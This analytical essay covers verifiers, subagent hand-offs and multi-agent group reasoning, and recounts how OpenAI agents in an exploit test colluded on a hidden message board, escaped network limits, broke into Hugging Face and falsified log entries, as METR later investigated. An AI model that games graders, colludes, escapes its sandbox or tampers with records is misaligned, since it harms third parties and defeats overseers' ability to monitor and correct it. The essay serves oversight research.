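This only works if the engineer guesses what to change. If the verifier relies on a pattern she has not thought of, she would have to examine its activations. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a method that could partly help. It shows a model a question with several candidate answers and uses the model's internal states to identify which one the model recognises as correct. Across eight models, the method identified that answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, where chance is 0.25. Applied to the hospital's verifier, it might reveal that the verifier recognised the right dose and scored it low anyway, but it would not reveal what lowered the score.

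### A verifier trained to agree with people

The verifier's score may also be designed to predict something other than the truth. A reward model trained on human preferences achieves its lowest error by predicting what people will prefer, even when they are mistaken. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), for example, participants who reviewed the work of computer-using agents missed small errors with large effects. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* notes that people also prefer fluent, confident and agreeable answers.

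Such a verifier may therefore be a human simulator, which computes what a person would conclude about an answer. If the doctors who rated the training examples tended to overlook a certain kidney problem, the verifier would score best in training by overlooking it too. The verifier may have learned more medicine from its training text than any one rater knows, so its activations might represent the problem even when its score ignores it. The score would then predict whether a doctor would approve of the answer, although the hospital wanted to know whether the answer was right.

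The SmartVault has the same structure, but it searches through action sequences where the hospital uses sampling, and it uses a model of human judgment where the hospital uses a verifier. The language model doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. If some of its drafts happen to be wrong in a way that people find convincing, the verifier will select them.

A calculation shows the effect of this as the number of drafts grows. Suppose 5% of drafts are right, 1% are wrong but so persuasive that the verifier scores them above every right one, and the rest are wrong and score below every right one. The system returns a right answer if the sample contains at least one right draft and no persuasive wrong one. For *n* drafts, this has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.94ⁿ.

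| Drafts | At least one is right | The doctor receives a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 36.6% |
| 35 | 83.4% | 58.9% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 36.4% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 4.9% |

Extra drafts help at first because a right answer becomes more likely to appear among them. After about 35, they mostly make the verifier more likely to pick a persuasive wrong answer. The percentages are invented, but any verifier that consistently prefers some type of wrong answer has this problem if the model can produce that type.

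Adding more verifiers might not solve this problem. Weaver's equation assumes that verifiers make independent mistakes. If all of them learned from people with the same blind spot, they would agree on wrong answers, and Weaver could rate them as accurate because they agreed. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, and attributed this to shared biases on hard examples.

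So far this argument rests only on how developers train such verifiers, and a verifier could turn out better than its raters. Researchers could test this by training one on the judgements of non-specialists, then giving it questions that non-specialists get wrong and experts get right. If its scores agreed with the experts, it would have learned something closer to the truth than to its raters' opinions. That would be encouraging, but researchers can't run the same test on questions that the experts also get wrong, which are the ones ARC worried about. The probe in *Inside-Out* has the same limitation, since Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested it on facts with known answers.

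### Checks that people can read

Some verifiers can check answers without a human approving each one. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Other programs run an agent's code on test inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. When such a program rejects an answer, an engineer can find the step or test that failed. The rule and the values the program used are readable, so she doesn't need a reporter to translate the verifier's internal state.

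These checks can still be wrong or incomplete. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official verifiers of several benchmarks, partly by having a language model read their source code. The verifiers were more often too lenient than too strict. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, the tests for 6 of 66 tasks accepted an output that had been deliberately made defective. A system that draws hundreds of candidates could find such a loophole just as it could find a persuasive mistake.

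A failed check is usually stronger evidence than a passed one, since a test can only catch the faults it covers. The agents that Luo and colleagues studied were nearly always right when their checks exposed an error, but when the checks found no error, the solution was correct only 51.52% of the time. Lean is much stricter, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that it cannot process every mathematical proof. It also doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what the user meant.

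The hospital could write a program that compares each drafted dose with a table of maximum doses for each level of kidney function. If the program rejected a draft, the log would show the dose, the patient's result and the line of the table that it applied. If the table was out of date, a pharmacist could find the mistake by reading the table. But the hospital can't use a table to decide whether this patient should take an antibiotic at all, and for that question it may have only the learned verifier's score.

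## Subagents whose findings do not reach the final answer

When a verifier discards the right dose, the log at least shows that dose and its score. An answer can also be lost without any component rejecting it. A better message from the records subagent would have kept the allergy letter from being lost. In the case of the two drugs, a component has to combine two messages, which is much harder for groups of language models than it sounds.

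### One agent has the fact and another needs it

In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) measured how often a fact disappears between two model runs. In the benchmark, a model must build a working AI agent for a business, such as one that checks whether documents breach company policy. The model can interview a simulated customer, who reveals details only when asked. In the researchers' own harness, an orchestrator conducts the interview and gives the programming to a coding subagent. The subagent reads only what the orchestrator writes to it. Each request starts a new conversation, but the files from earlier requests remain.

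According to the orchestrator's instructions, documents arrive in a structure with three named fields, and the "file_data" field contains the encoded document. In one build of the compliance-review agent, Claude Opus 4.8, as orchestrator, told its subagent that "The document text is whatever is in the input". The subagent had to guess the field name and wrote code that looked for "content", "data" and "b64", so the finished agent never saw the contract it was reviewing. It still scored 0.37 out of 1, while a build whose instructions mentioned the file data scored 0.50, so the fault would have been hard to detect from the score alone.

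Srivastava and colleagues then searched 292 builds by seven models for the required field names, which are convenient to study because a program either contains them or doesn't. They sorted 54 failures into three kinds:

| Failure | What happened | Builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off loss | The orchestrator had the field name but never wrote it to the subagent | 29 |
| Elicitation gap | The orchestrator never obtained the field name | 19 |
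| Implementation error | The orchestrator passed the name on, but the subagent still got it wrong | 6 |

All 29 hand-off losses involve the attached document, and the other 25 failures involve the fields of the finished agent's replies. Two more builds failed to read attachments even though the orchestrator had passed the name on, but the count of 54 does not seem to include them. Only three of the seven tasks involve attachments, so losses occurred in 10% of all builds but 23% of the builds where they could happen. Compliance review accounts for 24 of the 29 losses, probably because its task description has no section on the interface.

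Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the name in 18 builds each. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it four times, and GPT-OSS-120B lost it eight times. Compliance builds with a hand-off loss scored 0.18 on average, and the others scored 0.44. The loss can't explain the whole difference, because weaker models lose the name more often and also write worse programs. The audit could find only lost field names. A customer's remark about an exception to a policy could disappear in the same way, and no text search would find it.

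In these cases, an engineer with a complete log can see that the field name is in the orchestrator's prompt but missing from the instructions, so she doesn't need to elicit anything from a network. The elicitation gaps are also easy to explain, since the customer would have answered but the models didn't ask. Models are not very good at asking. Opus 5, the best of them, obtained 65% of the requirements, compared with 83% for people who tried the same tasks. When the researchers wrote all the requirements into the task description instead, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 improved in all four comparisons, by 7 to 20 points, though nobody tested whether these gains exceed the ordinary variation between builds.

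A system can avoid hand-off losses by letting the receiving component read the original text instead of relying on a paraphrase. In Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses of Anthropic and OpenAI, the agent that writes the program reads the specification from a file, and none of the three models tested there failed to read attachments. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give their subagent the same file. The hospital could use a file in the other direction, with the records subagent saving the passages it read for the answering component to open. The answering component could then find the allergy even if the subagent's summary left it out.

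### Deciding what each subagent should be told

Some information should stay with one role, so the orchestrator should not avoid hand-off losses by sending everything to every subagent. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which subagent needs which information. Each of its 110 scenarios describes two to six subagents and supplies 7 to 13 pieces of information. The model must give each subagent exactly the pieces it needs, either by listing their numbers or by writing the actual prompts. One piece is a decoy useful only to the orchestrator, such as a tip on how to format prompts.

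A response passes only if every piece goes to the right subagents and no others. The 33 models passed 17.2% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 did best, at 62.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 13.9% of the time.

Under this standard, a model can get most individual decisions right and still usually fail, because each scenario contains many decisions and one mistake fails it. When Opus 4.8 listed pieces by number, it included 95.3% of what the subagents needed but passed only 17.7% of the time. Whether the standard is too harsh depends on which piece is missing. The models were especially likely to leave out background that several subagents share. Depending on how the scenario arranged the roles, they left it out for 12% to 39% of the subagents that do the work and 17% to 45% of those that review that work. The records subagent in the two-drug case lacked this kind of background, since nobody had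 told it that the doctor was asking about Y.

Models also sent subagents information they did not need. This happened about 2.2 times per scenario when models listed pieces by number, and even GPT-5.5 did it about once in every two scenarios. Sun and colleagues give the example of a programmer who receives the private tests meant for the reviewer and can then write code that passes them without solving the problem. The hospital would have a similar problem if its drafting model could read the verifier's checklist.

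Sun and colleagues scored only the prompts and did not run any subagents, so nobody knows how many of these mistakes would have changed a result. They also decided for themselves which subagent needs which piece, and other people might assign some pieces differently.

Anthropic met the same difficulty in practice. Its *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides a user's question among subagents, which search in parallel and send back condensed findings. In early versions, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent now gives each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. Users had also complained that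 the agents missed obvious information, and staff could not see why until they recorded full traces of the runs.

The condensing is deliberate, because the subagents can together read far more than fits into one model's context window. With Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system beat a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. But Anthropic warned that this design works poorly for tasks in which agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other. The doctor's question about Y is such a task, but the orchestrator could not have detected this from the question's wording.

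### No agent has the whole

Psychologists have studied this situation in human groups since 1985, when Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden profile. In this design, every member of a group knows a set of shared facts that favour a wrong choice. Each member also knows a private fact, and the group can identify the right choice only by combining the private facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turns this design into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for language models.

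In one task, four agents play the leaders of a village who must choose where to evacuate. All of them know seven facts, and each has one more:

| Destination | What all four know | What only one agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge leads there; its hotels have supplies | Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge. Agent 2: a dam upstream is about to release water |
| East Town | A tunnel leads there; it offers shelter and volunteers | Agent 3: the supply truck was heading for the tunnel. Agent 4: a massive fire is blocking the truck |
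| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there; its school lacks privacy; a mudslide blocks the trails | Nothing |

The right answer is North Hill, by the driveway. Ruling out the bridge requires combining the facts held by agents 1 and 2, and ruling out the tunnel requires combining those held by agents 3 and 4. As in the problem of the two drugs, the group has distributed knowledge of the answer, but no agent knows it. The agents don't learn that their information differs. They take turns writing one or two sentences, and after several rounds each agent votes.

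Li and colleagues first tried three tasks, including this one, on people and on GPT-4.1. The figures are the share of correct votes:

| Group members | Before discussion | After discussion | Given all the facts, without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in groups of four | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, in groups of four | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about half of the gap between the first and last figures for people, and about a third for GPT-4.1. So people also have this weakness, even with a financial stake in the result.

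Across all 65 tasks and 15 models from four companies, groups voted correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best groups, at 67.1%, but reached 98.1% when each agent had all the facts. Discussion did not improve GPT-5 Nano's results. How well a model reasoned on its own poorly predicted how well its groups did. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but it would be risky to assume that newer, more capable models don't have the same problem.

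The figure for single agents partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of them, selected from 200 attempts. Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 itself solved at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with one agent's share. They did not select tasks based on results after discussion, so the low figure for groups is more informative.

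### Why talking helped so little

The agents could combine the facts once somebody had stated them. In one experiment on 18 tasks, the harness added everything each agent knew to its first message. This raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. In an ordinary discussion, weaker groups repeated the facts everyone had and quickly agreed on the choice those facts favoured, before the agents had shared most of their private facts.

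Instructions alone only partly fixed this. On the original three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 36.7% when the prompt stated that the agents had different information, and to 46.7% when it instructed them to share all of it. Adding an agent told to disagree had inconsistent effects. With one such agent in a group of four, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%.

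Larger groups seemed to gain less from discussion. With GPT-4.1, discussion added 34.8 points in groups of three, 25.0 in groups of four and 0.6 in groups of seven. This would matter to anyone who adds subagents to cover more material. The decline is plausible, but this experiment doesn't show how steep it is. Groups of six gained more than groups of five, each size above four had only five tasks, and the tasks differed between sizes. Larger groups also had more private facts to combine.

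A short protocol helped much more than instructions did. For two rounds, each agent states one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Then each agent sums up the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts, and votes. On the same 18 tasks, the results were:

| Model | Ordinary discussion | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% |
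| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% |

Li and colleagues point out that the protocol never tells the agents that their information differs. However, an agent in the evacuation task has only eight short facts, one of them private, so requiring it to state one or two in each round makes it likely to reveal the private one. A subagent that has read sixty pages of a patient's file would have thousands of facts to choose from, and the requirement would help only if the subagent chose the right ones.

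### Pooling the records

Li and colleagues used the agents with all the facts as a point of comparison, but the same setup is also a way to elicit what a system knows. An investigator can collect everything the subagents read, put it into one prompt and ask a single model. In the example of the two drugs, the prompt would include both the patient's file and the pharmacy's bulletin.

This has a major advantage over the reporter that ARC wanted, because the investigator can require the model to quote the lines its answer is based on. The doctor might never have found "he takes X" and "Y is dangerous with X" among thousands of lines, but once she has both in front of her, she can see the danger without trusting the model. If the model answers that it found no danger, however, it has no lines to quote, and she can't check its answer.

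Pooling works best when the records are short, everything in them matters and all the relevant knowledge is in writing. HiddenBench meets all three conditions. Its evacuation task has eleven facts, and the instructions for generating tasks required the answer to depend on every private fact.

Even then, a model with everything in front of it can do worse than a group with a good chairman. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, built a controller that directs the discussion. After every message, each agent reports how likely it thinks each option is, given the discussion so far and its own private fact. The controller uses these reports and the transcript to calculate a measure of how badly the discussion is going:

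*J* = uncertainty + disagreement + repetition + length + premature agreement − new evidence,

where each term has a fixed weight. It then proposes one of four moves. It can challenge the leading answer, ask a dissenter to explain, request a fact that nobody has mentioned, or bring in an agent that has said little. For a challenge or an explanation, it calls on the agent whose probabilities differ most from the group's average. For new facts, it calls on the agent that has spoken least, since that agent is the likeliest to have something left to tell.

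The harness first tries each move on a copy of the discussion and computes the resulting *J*. The regret of a move is its *J* minus the lowest *J* that any move achieved. If the regret of the proposed move exceeds a threshold, the harness substitutes the best move. The threshold is set from earlier discussions so that, for instance, nine in ten proposed moves should have regret below it. This statistical guarantee covers only *J* one step ahead, so the group may still reach the wrong answer.

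Averaged over 12 models, the accuracy of the groups' final choices was:

| Condition | HiddenBench | Travel-planning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent votes on its own facts | 8.7% | 25.4% |
| Discussion in fixed turns | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| Each agent has all the facts, without discussion | 69.9% | 36.6% |
| Discussion directed by a rule-based controller | 83.0% | 65.4% |

On HiddenBench, the pooled condition falls short mainly for small models. Qwen3-4B reached 36.9% with all the facts and 73.3% in a directed discussion, while DeepSeek-v4-Pro reached 95.4% with all the facts and 100% in discussion. The two conditions may also cover different tasks. The accuracies for directed discussion are all multiples of 1/45, which 65 tasks would rarely produce, so Babu and colleagues may have used only 45 tasks there and kept the rest for calibration.

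The travel tasks count more heavily against pooling, since even an undirected discussion in fixed turns beat it by 13 points. Babu and colleagues generated these tasks themselves because they could not get the data for the benchmark they intended to use. They suggest that a model with all the facts in one prompt may overlook some, confuse how they relate to each other, or settle on an answer too soon. A simpler explanation is that discussion gives the models more computation, because each agent reads and writes several times, whereas the pooled agents vote once. Nobody has yet tested this by giving a pooled model the same number of calls. The closest experiment is the one in which the harness disclosed everything and the agents then talked. Its results of over 90% suggest that an investigator should pool the records and then have the model work through them in stages.

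For a real hospital, length is a more basic obstacle. If ten subagents each read 300,000 tokens, the pooled record runs to three million, more than most models accept in one prompt. Anthropic uses subagents because the material doesn't fit. Somebody then has to select what goes into the pool, and it is hard to pick the right two lines without already suspecting that they belong together. If the patient's file and the pharmacy's bulletins have 2,000 lines each, there are four million possible pairs. Checking for a familiar kind of danger takes little compute, because one can search the bulletins for each of the patient's twelve drugs together with Y. But that works because pharmacists already know that drugs interact, and there is no similar list to search for a kind of danger nobody has thought of.

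Pooling also does not recover knowledge that was never written down. For the patient with failing kidneys, the second model might well track the same pattern in the blood results and not mention it either. Pooling can even lose knowledge. If the hospital's drug subagent is a model specially trained in pharmacy, a general model that reads the same pages lacks what the specialist learned in training.

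### Questioning each subagent separately

An investigator can instead restore each subagent's conversation from the log and question it. The records then don't all have to fit into one prompt, and each question goes to the model that did the reading, which can also draw on what it learned in training. This suits cases where one agent has the fact. The records subagent would probably produce the letter if asked whether the patient ever reacted badly to a sulfonamide. The orchestrator in AppSci-Bench could name the field from its own prompt if asked how documents reach the finished program.

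For a hidden profile, however, the method fails if the investigator asks for the conclusion. Li and colleagues in effect ran this test by having each agent vote before the discussion. Across the 15 models, 8.2% to 21.7% of those votes were right, and nothing suggests that the agents were hiding anything.

Better reporters for the individual models would not help. Suppose ARC had solved ELK and the hospital fitted a direct translator to each subagent. If the doctor asked whether Y is dangerous for this patient, the translators for the records subagent and the drug subagent would each truthfully answer that its model has no sign of danger, and the doctor would still go ahead. Solving ELK for each model in a system is probably necessary when any of them may have hidden knowledge, but it is not sufficient when the knowledge comes only from combining what different models know.

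The investigator does better to ask for facts. "List every drug that the patient takes" and "List every drug that is dangerous in combination with Y" each have a plain answer, and X appears in both. She still has to pool the answers, but she is now comparing two short lists instead of reading thousands of lines. The protocol in HiddenBench works in roughly the same way.

The investigator should not ask each subagent only for what is important, because a subagent judges importance by what it has read. Agent 1 in the village example might not mention the river, because water still below the bridge looks like good news to anyone who hasn't heard about the dam. Asking for all facts of a certain kind, such as drugs, allergies or water levels, leaves less to the subagent's judgement. But the investigator has to know which kinds matter, and in the case of the failing kidneys she would again not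 know what to ask for.

Separate questions can also reveal another kind of loss, when an agent had doubts but went along with the others. The prompts in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) make each agent give two answers in every round, one public and one that the other agents never see. Each agent also chooses which of its own documents, if any, to share with the group. An investigator can use this record to distinguish an agent that never suspected the right answer from one that favoured it privately but gave the majority's answer publicly. A pooled record of what the agents read would look the same in both cases.

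## The 2026 Hugging Face attack: what the agents' records revealed, and when

In the summer of 2026, investigators had both the messages and the private reasoning of a much larger group of agents. These agents were running inside OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had organised the attack through written messages, which stayed on OpenAI's servers along with their chains of thought. Even so, OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents had carried out the attack until a week after it ended.

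The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI was running it on tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Most of the agents that joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reported in its technical report of August 2026 that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

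This message board turned separate agents into something like a single AI system, although nobody had designed it. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, led an outside investigation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board between July 8 and July 13. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

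### What OpenAI could have known

The two reports together give this chronology:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left each other notes on the package server and reached the internet through it | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the server | Staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
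| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server | Staff found the break-in and rebuilt the server, and OpenAI let testing resume |
| July 8–10 | Set up a new message board and shared Hugging Face login credentials that they had found online | Nothing, as far as either report shows |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| July 16–17 | Continued to use the message board | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
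| July 19–20 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to its agents, and then to the connection with Hugging Face |

The events of May and June alone were not enough to predict the attack on Hugging Face. But by June 27, some OpenAI staff knew that agents were using the server to communicate and to get around network limits. OpenAI wrote that when the server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the message board existed or what it meant. The information had not passed from one group of people to the other, much as an orchestrator can fail to pass a field name to its subagent. Staff repaired the weaknesses they had found, but the agents had a new message board within three days.

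The records became more specific on July 10, when an agent posted working credentials for Hugging Face accounts. The first break-in came about 19 hours later, so someone who read the message promptly could have warned Hugging Face in time.

After Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, a simple text search of OpenAI's transcripts might have been enough to find the attacker. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had written about the company in them, and OpenAI later selected transcripts for METR partly by looking for mentions of Hugging Face's web address. But on July 17 OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim, and it had no reason yet to search its own test runs for the attacker.

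On July 20, OpenAI's staff were following up a separate alert when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own evidence. Each company had part of the evidence, like the two subagents in the case of the two drugs, and a single exchange between them linked the agents to the attack.

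### Six days of reading

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, read the records at its offices for six days over three visits. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged three million, the final set of about 1,300 came to roughly four billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about a century of working days to read them all.

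OpenAI let the investigators use GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 400 million tokens a minute, fast enough in principle to process that much text in ten minutes. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on Sol. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript.

The investigators first had to check whether they had the right transcripts. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 and then, at the investigators' request, about 200 more. It had selected these by looking for signs of the intrusion. The investigators later drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, but the investigators could identify the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly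 30% of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI added about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it included every ExploitGym run from that week that a simple search linked to the message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact step at which an agent wrote them, and nearly all the rest to a particular agent. Anyone with two overlapping records can estimate how complete one is by tracing a sample from the other in this way, and the result is much better evidence than an assurance from whoever selected the files.

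The wider set of records let the investigators correct earlier mistakes. They had taken "PHASEONE" in the messages for a stage of a project, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. That agent's successor had assigned work to many of the other agents. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, said their view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days, according to The Indian Express.

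The investigators could not answer some questions. OpenAI limited their inquiry to events up to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems was probably more important for judging the incident's severity. METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including finding which training led to the behaviour, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

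The investigators also could not restore most of the agents' conversations to question the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the attack. Everything the investigators learned about that model's agents came from text the agents had already produced.

### AI readers that believed what they read

Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told reporters that the AI readers' main fault was being "very credulous". They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

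In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the original account may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it. METR saw no sign that either reader was lying.

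The readers also made plainer errors. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it.

Quotations from the records were less help here than in the case of the doctor and the two drugs, where they would be enough. The agents wrote to each other in abbreviations and invented terms such as "ResetNexus", so a quotation means little without its context, and the investigators often had to ask an AI reader for the context too.

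The investigators depended on a model's reports, so they faced part of ARC's problem. Sol had also run some of the agents that took part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled the investigators. They found no case of this but were not confident that they would have noticed one. Unlike in the SmartVault case, the evidence was in text, so a person with enough time could have checked any particular claim.

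METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors. But the investigators had only six days, so in practice they could either use AI to cover much more material and miss some of its errors, or read a few transcripts themselves.

OpenAI is expanding its use of AI to read agents' chains of thought while they work. It wrote that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because a monitor only has to raise an alarm, and many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the attack, and METR did not check the estimate.

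An alert also has to change what people do. The June alert led staff to the right test and to the message board, but they let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

### What the agents' reasoning added

The agents' actions alone would have been puzzling. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the code that would earn a passing score on any of their tasks. Yet they then spent days on elaborate schemes, including the attack on Hugging Face, to get the same score by other means.

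Their chains of thought explain this. The agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any code they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the code immediately. An investigator who saw only commands and results would have had to guess that the agents held this false belief.

The agents' reasoning also changed the explanation of the attack. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported, based on Hugging Face's investigation, that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face could examine what the agents did on its systems, but an agent that downloads records of earlier test runs may want either the answers in them or clues about how the runs were graded. After studying the chains of thought, METR concluded that the agents seemed to care more about the grading. OpenAI's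 report still describes them as looking for solutions.

METR was not equally sure of everything it concluded about the agents' reasons:

| Conclusion | Basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents joined the attack mainly to learn about the grading | AI readers' labels for 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour | The investigators had no time to inspect the labels in detail |
| Agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task | A search of 10 to 30 transcripts, with quotations from several | METR calls the evidence strong |
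| Agents almost never considered alerting a person | A search of all the transcripts, which found three to six real examples | None of those agents acted on the idea, but the search may have missed others |
| Agents rarely tried to avoid detection by people, as opposed to automated checks | Repeated searches, the last of them covering all the transcripts | METR could not exclude stronger cases |

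The labels for the busiest hour show how fine the distinction between motives was. The AI readers found an interest in the grading in 97 of the 100 transcripts and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When they had to choose a main motive, they chose the grading for about 60 agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30. METR warns that the two were often hard to tell apart. I would treat the claim about the main motive as likely, but no more than that—

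a careful reader of METR's report might reasonably say, given how little checking the labels received.

A few accurate quotations are enough to support the claim that agents recognised the limits of their task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The claim that agents almost never considered alerting anyone is harder to establish, because every example that the AI readers missed would count against it. All of these conclusions also assume that a model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasons.

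### Posts without the reasoning

In another case from the same summer, outside researchers analysed about 18,000 posts that agents had left on public wikis, mostly an old German-language one. The researchers, who published their analysis on the website collusion.wiki, had the posts but not the agents' chains of thought. These agents were apparently also from OpenAI, but the researchers believe they were distinct from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

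The agents had to answer a series of timed research questions. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to post on the wiki, and used it to share answers and find out what they would be asked next.

The researchers could learn a good deal from the posts, because agents that asked for answers were stating what they wanted. The researchers could also make a reasonable case that the agents were OpenAI's. Many used names like "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of the roughly 17,000 edits on the main wiki came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Visitors from OpenAI's network addresses appeared on June 21, and the posts almost stopped a day later.

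They could not determine whether the agents were in training or taking a test. They also think chains of thought would provide much more evidence about motives and strategy. For example, a posted answer alone does not show whether the agent recognised that it was breaking a rule. METR could address that question for the Hugging Face attack because it could read what agents had written privately.

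One advantage of the wiki posts is that anyone can download them and dispute the analysis. Only three outsiders read OpenAI's transcripts. OpenAI let METR publish only thirty passages of the original reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase many others. Most people therefore see only the reasoning that an AI reader selected, often in METR's paraphrase.

Outsiders often have even less to work with. Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, collects traces of agents on public websites. In one case from its *Incident Investigations*, agents split a program across 42 web addresses to analyse a piano recording for a test question. The entry lists both the model and its operator as unknown, so outsiders don't know whom to ask for a log.

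### Where to keep the log

Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack also looked into altering their own records, and METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small, obvious tests, but more skilful false entries would have been harder to detect. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports may refer to different copies of the logs, but neither explains the discrepancy, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

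The messages were more vulnerable to tampering than the transcripts. By July 19, agents had administrator access to the computers that ran the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board's contents until July 20. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had changed much, since they had little reason to, but could not rule out larger changes.

Some activity was missing for ordinary reasons. Some transcripts ended early, and others lost part of the work when the agent's computing environment restarted. METR estimates that its final set held a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. This was enough to reconstruct the main events, but the missing part could have included a rare act of concealment.

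An operator should therefore keep logs on a computer that the agents cannot reach. The agents should have no control over the component that writes the logs, which should be able to add entries but not change or delete old ones. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a server that was meant only to supply software, so an operator should not assume that a shared internal service is out of their reach.

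A protected log can still contain false entries if it copies what the agent's environment reports. Recording both sides of each exchange, which exposes cuts made by a harness, also helps expose false entries. If the records subagent's transcript showed that a search returned nothing, but the document store's log showed that it returned the allergy letter, an investigator would know that one of the records was wrong.

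## Written reasoning and messages that cannot be taken at face value

Even if the hospital's log is complete, nobody has tampered with it, and an investigator has time to read all of it, she may not find the reason for a bad answer. A model's written reasoning can omit whatever decided the answer. In some newer systems, models also send each other activations instead of text, so she may be unable to read any of their messages even if the log stores them all.

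### Hints that decide an answer but don't appear in the reasoning

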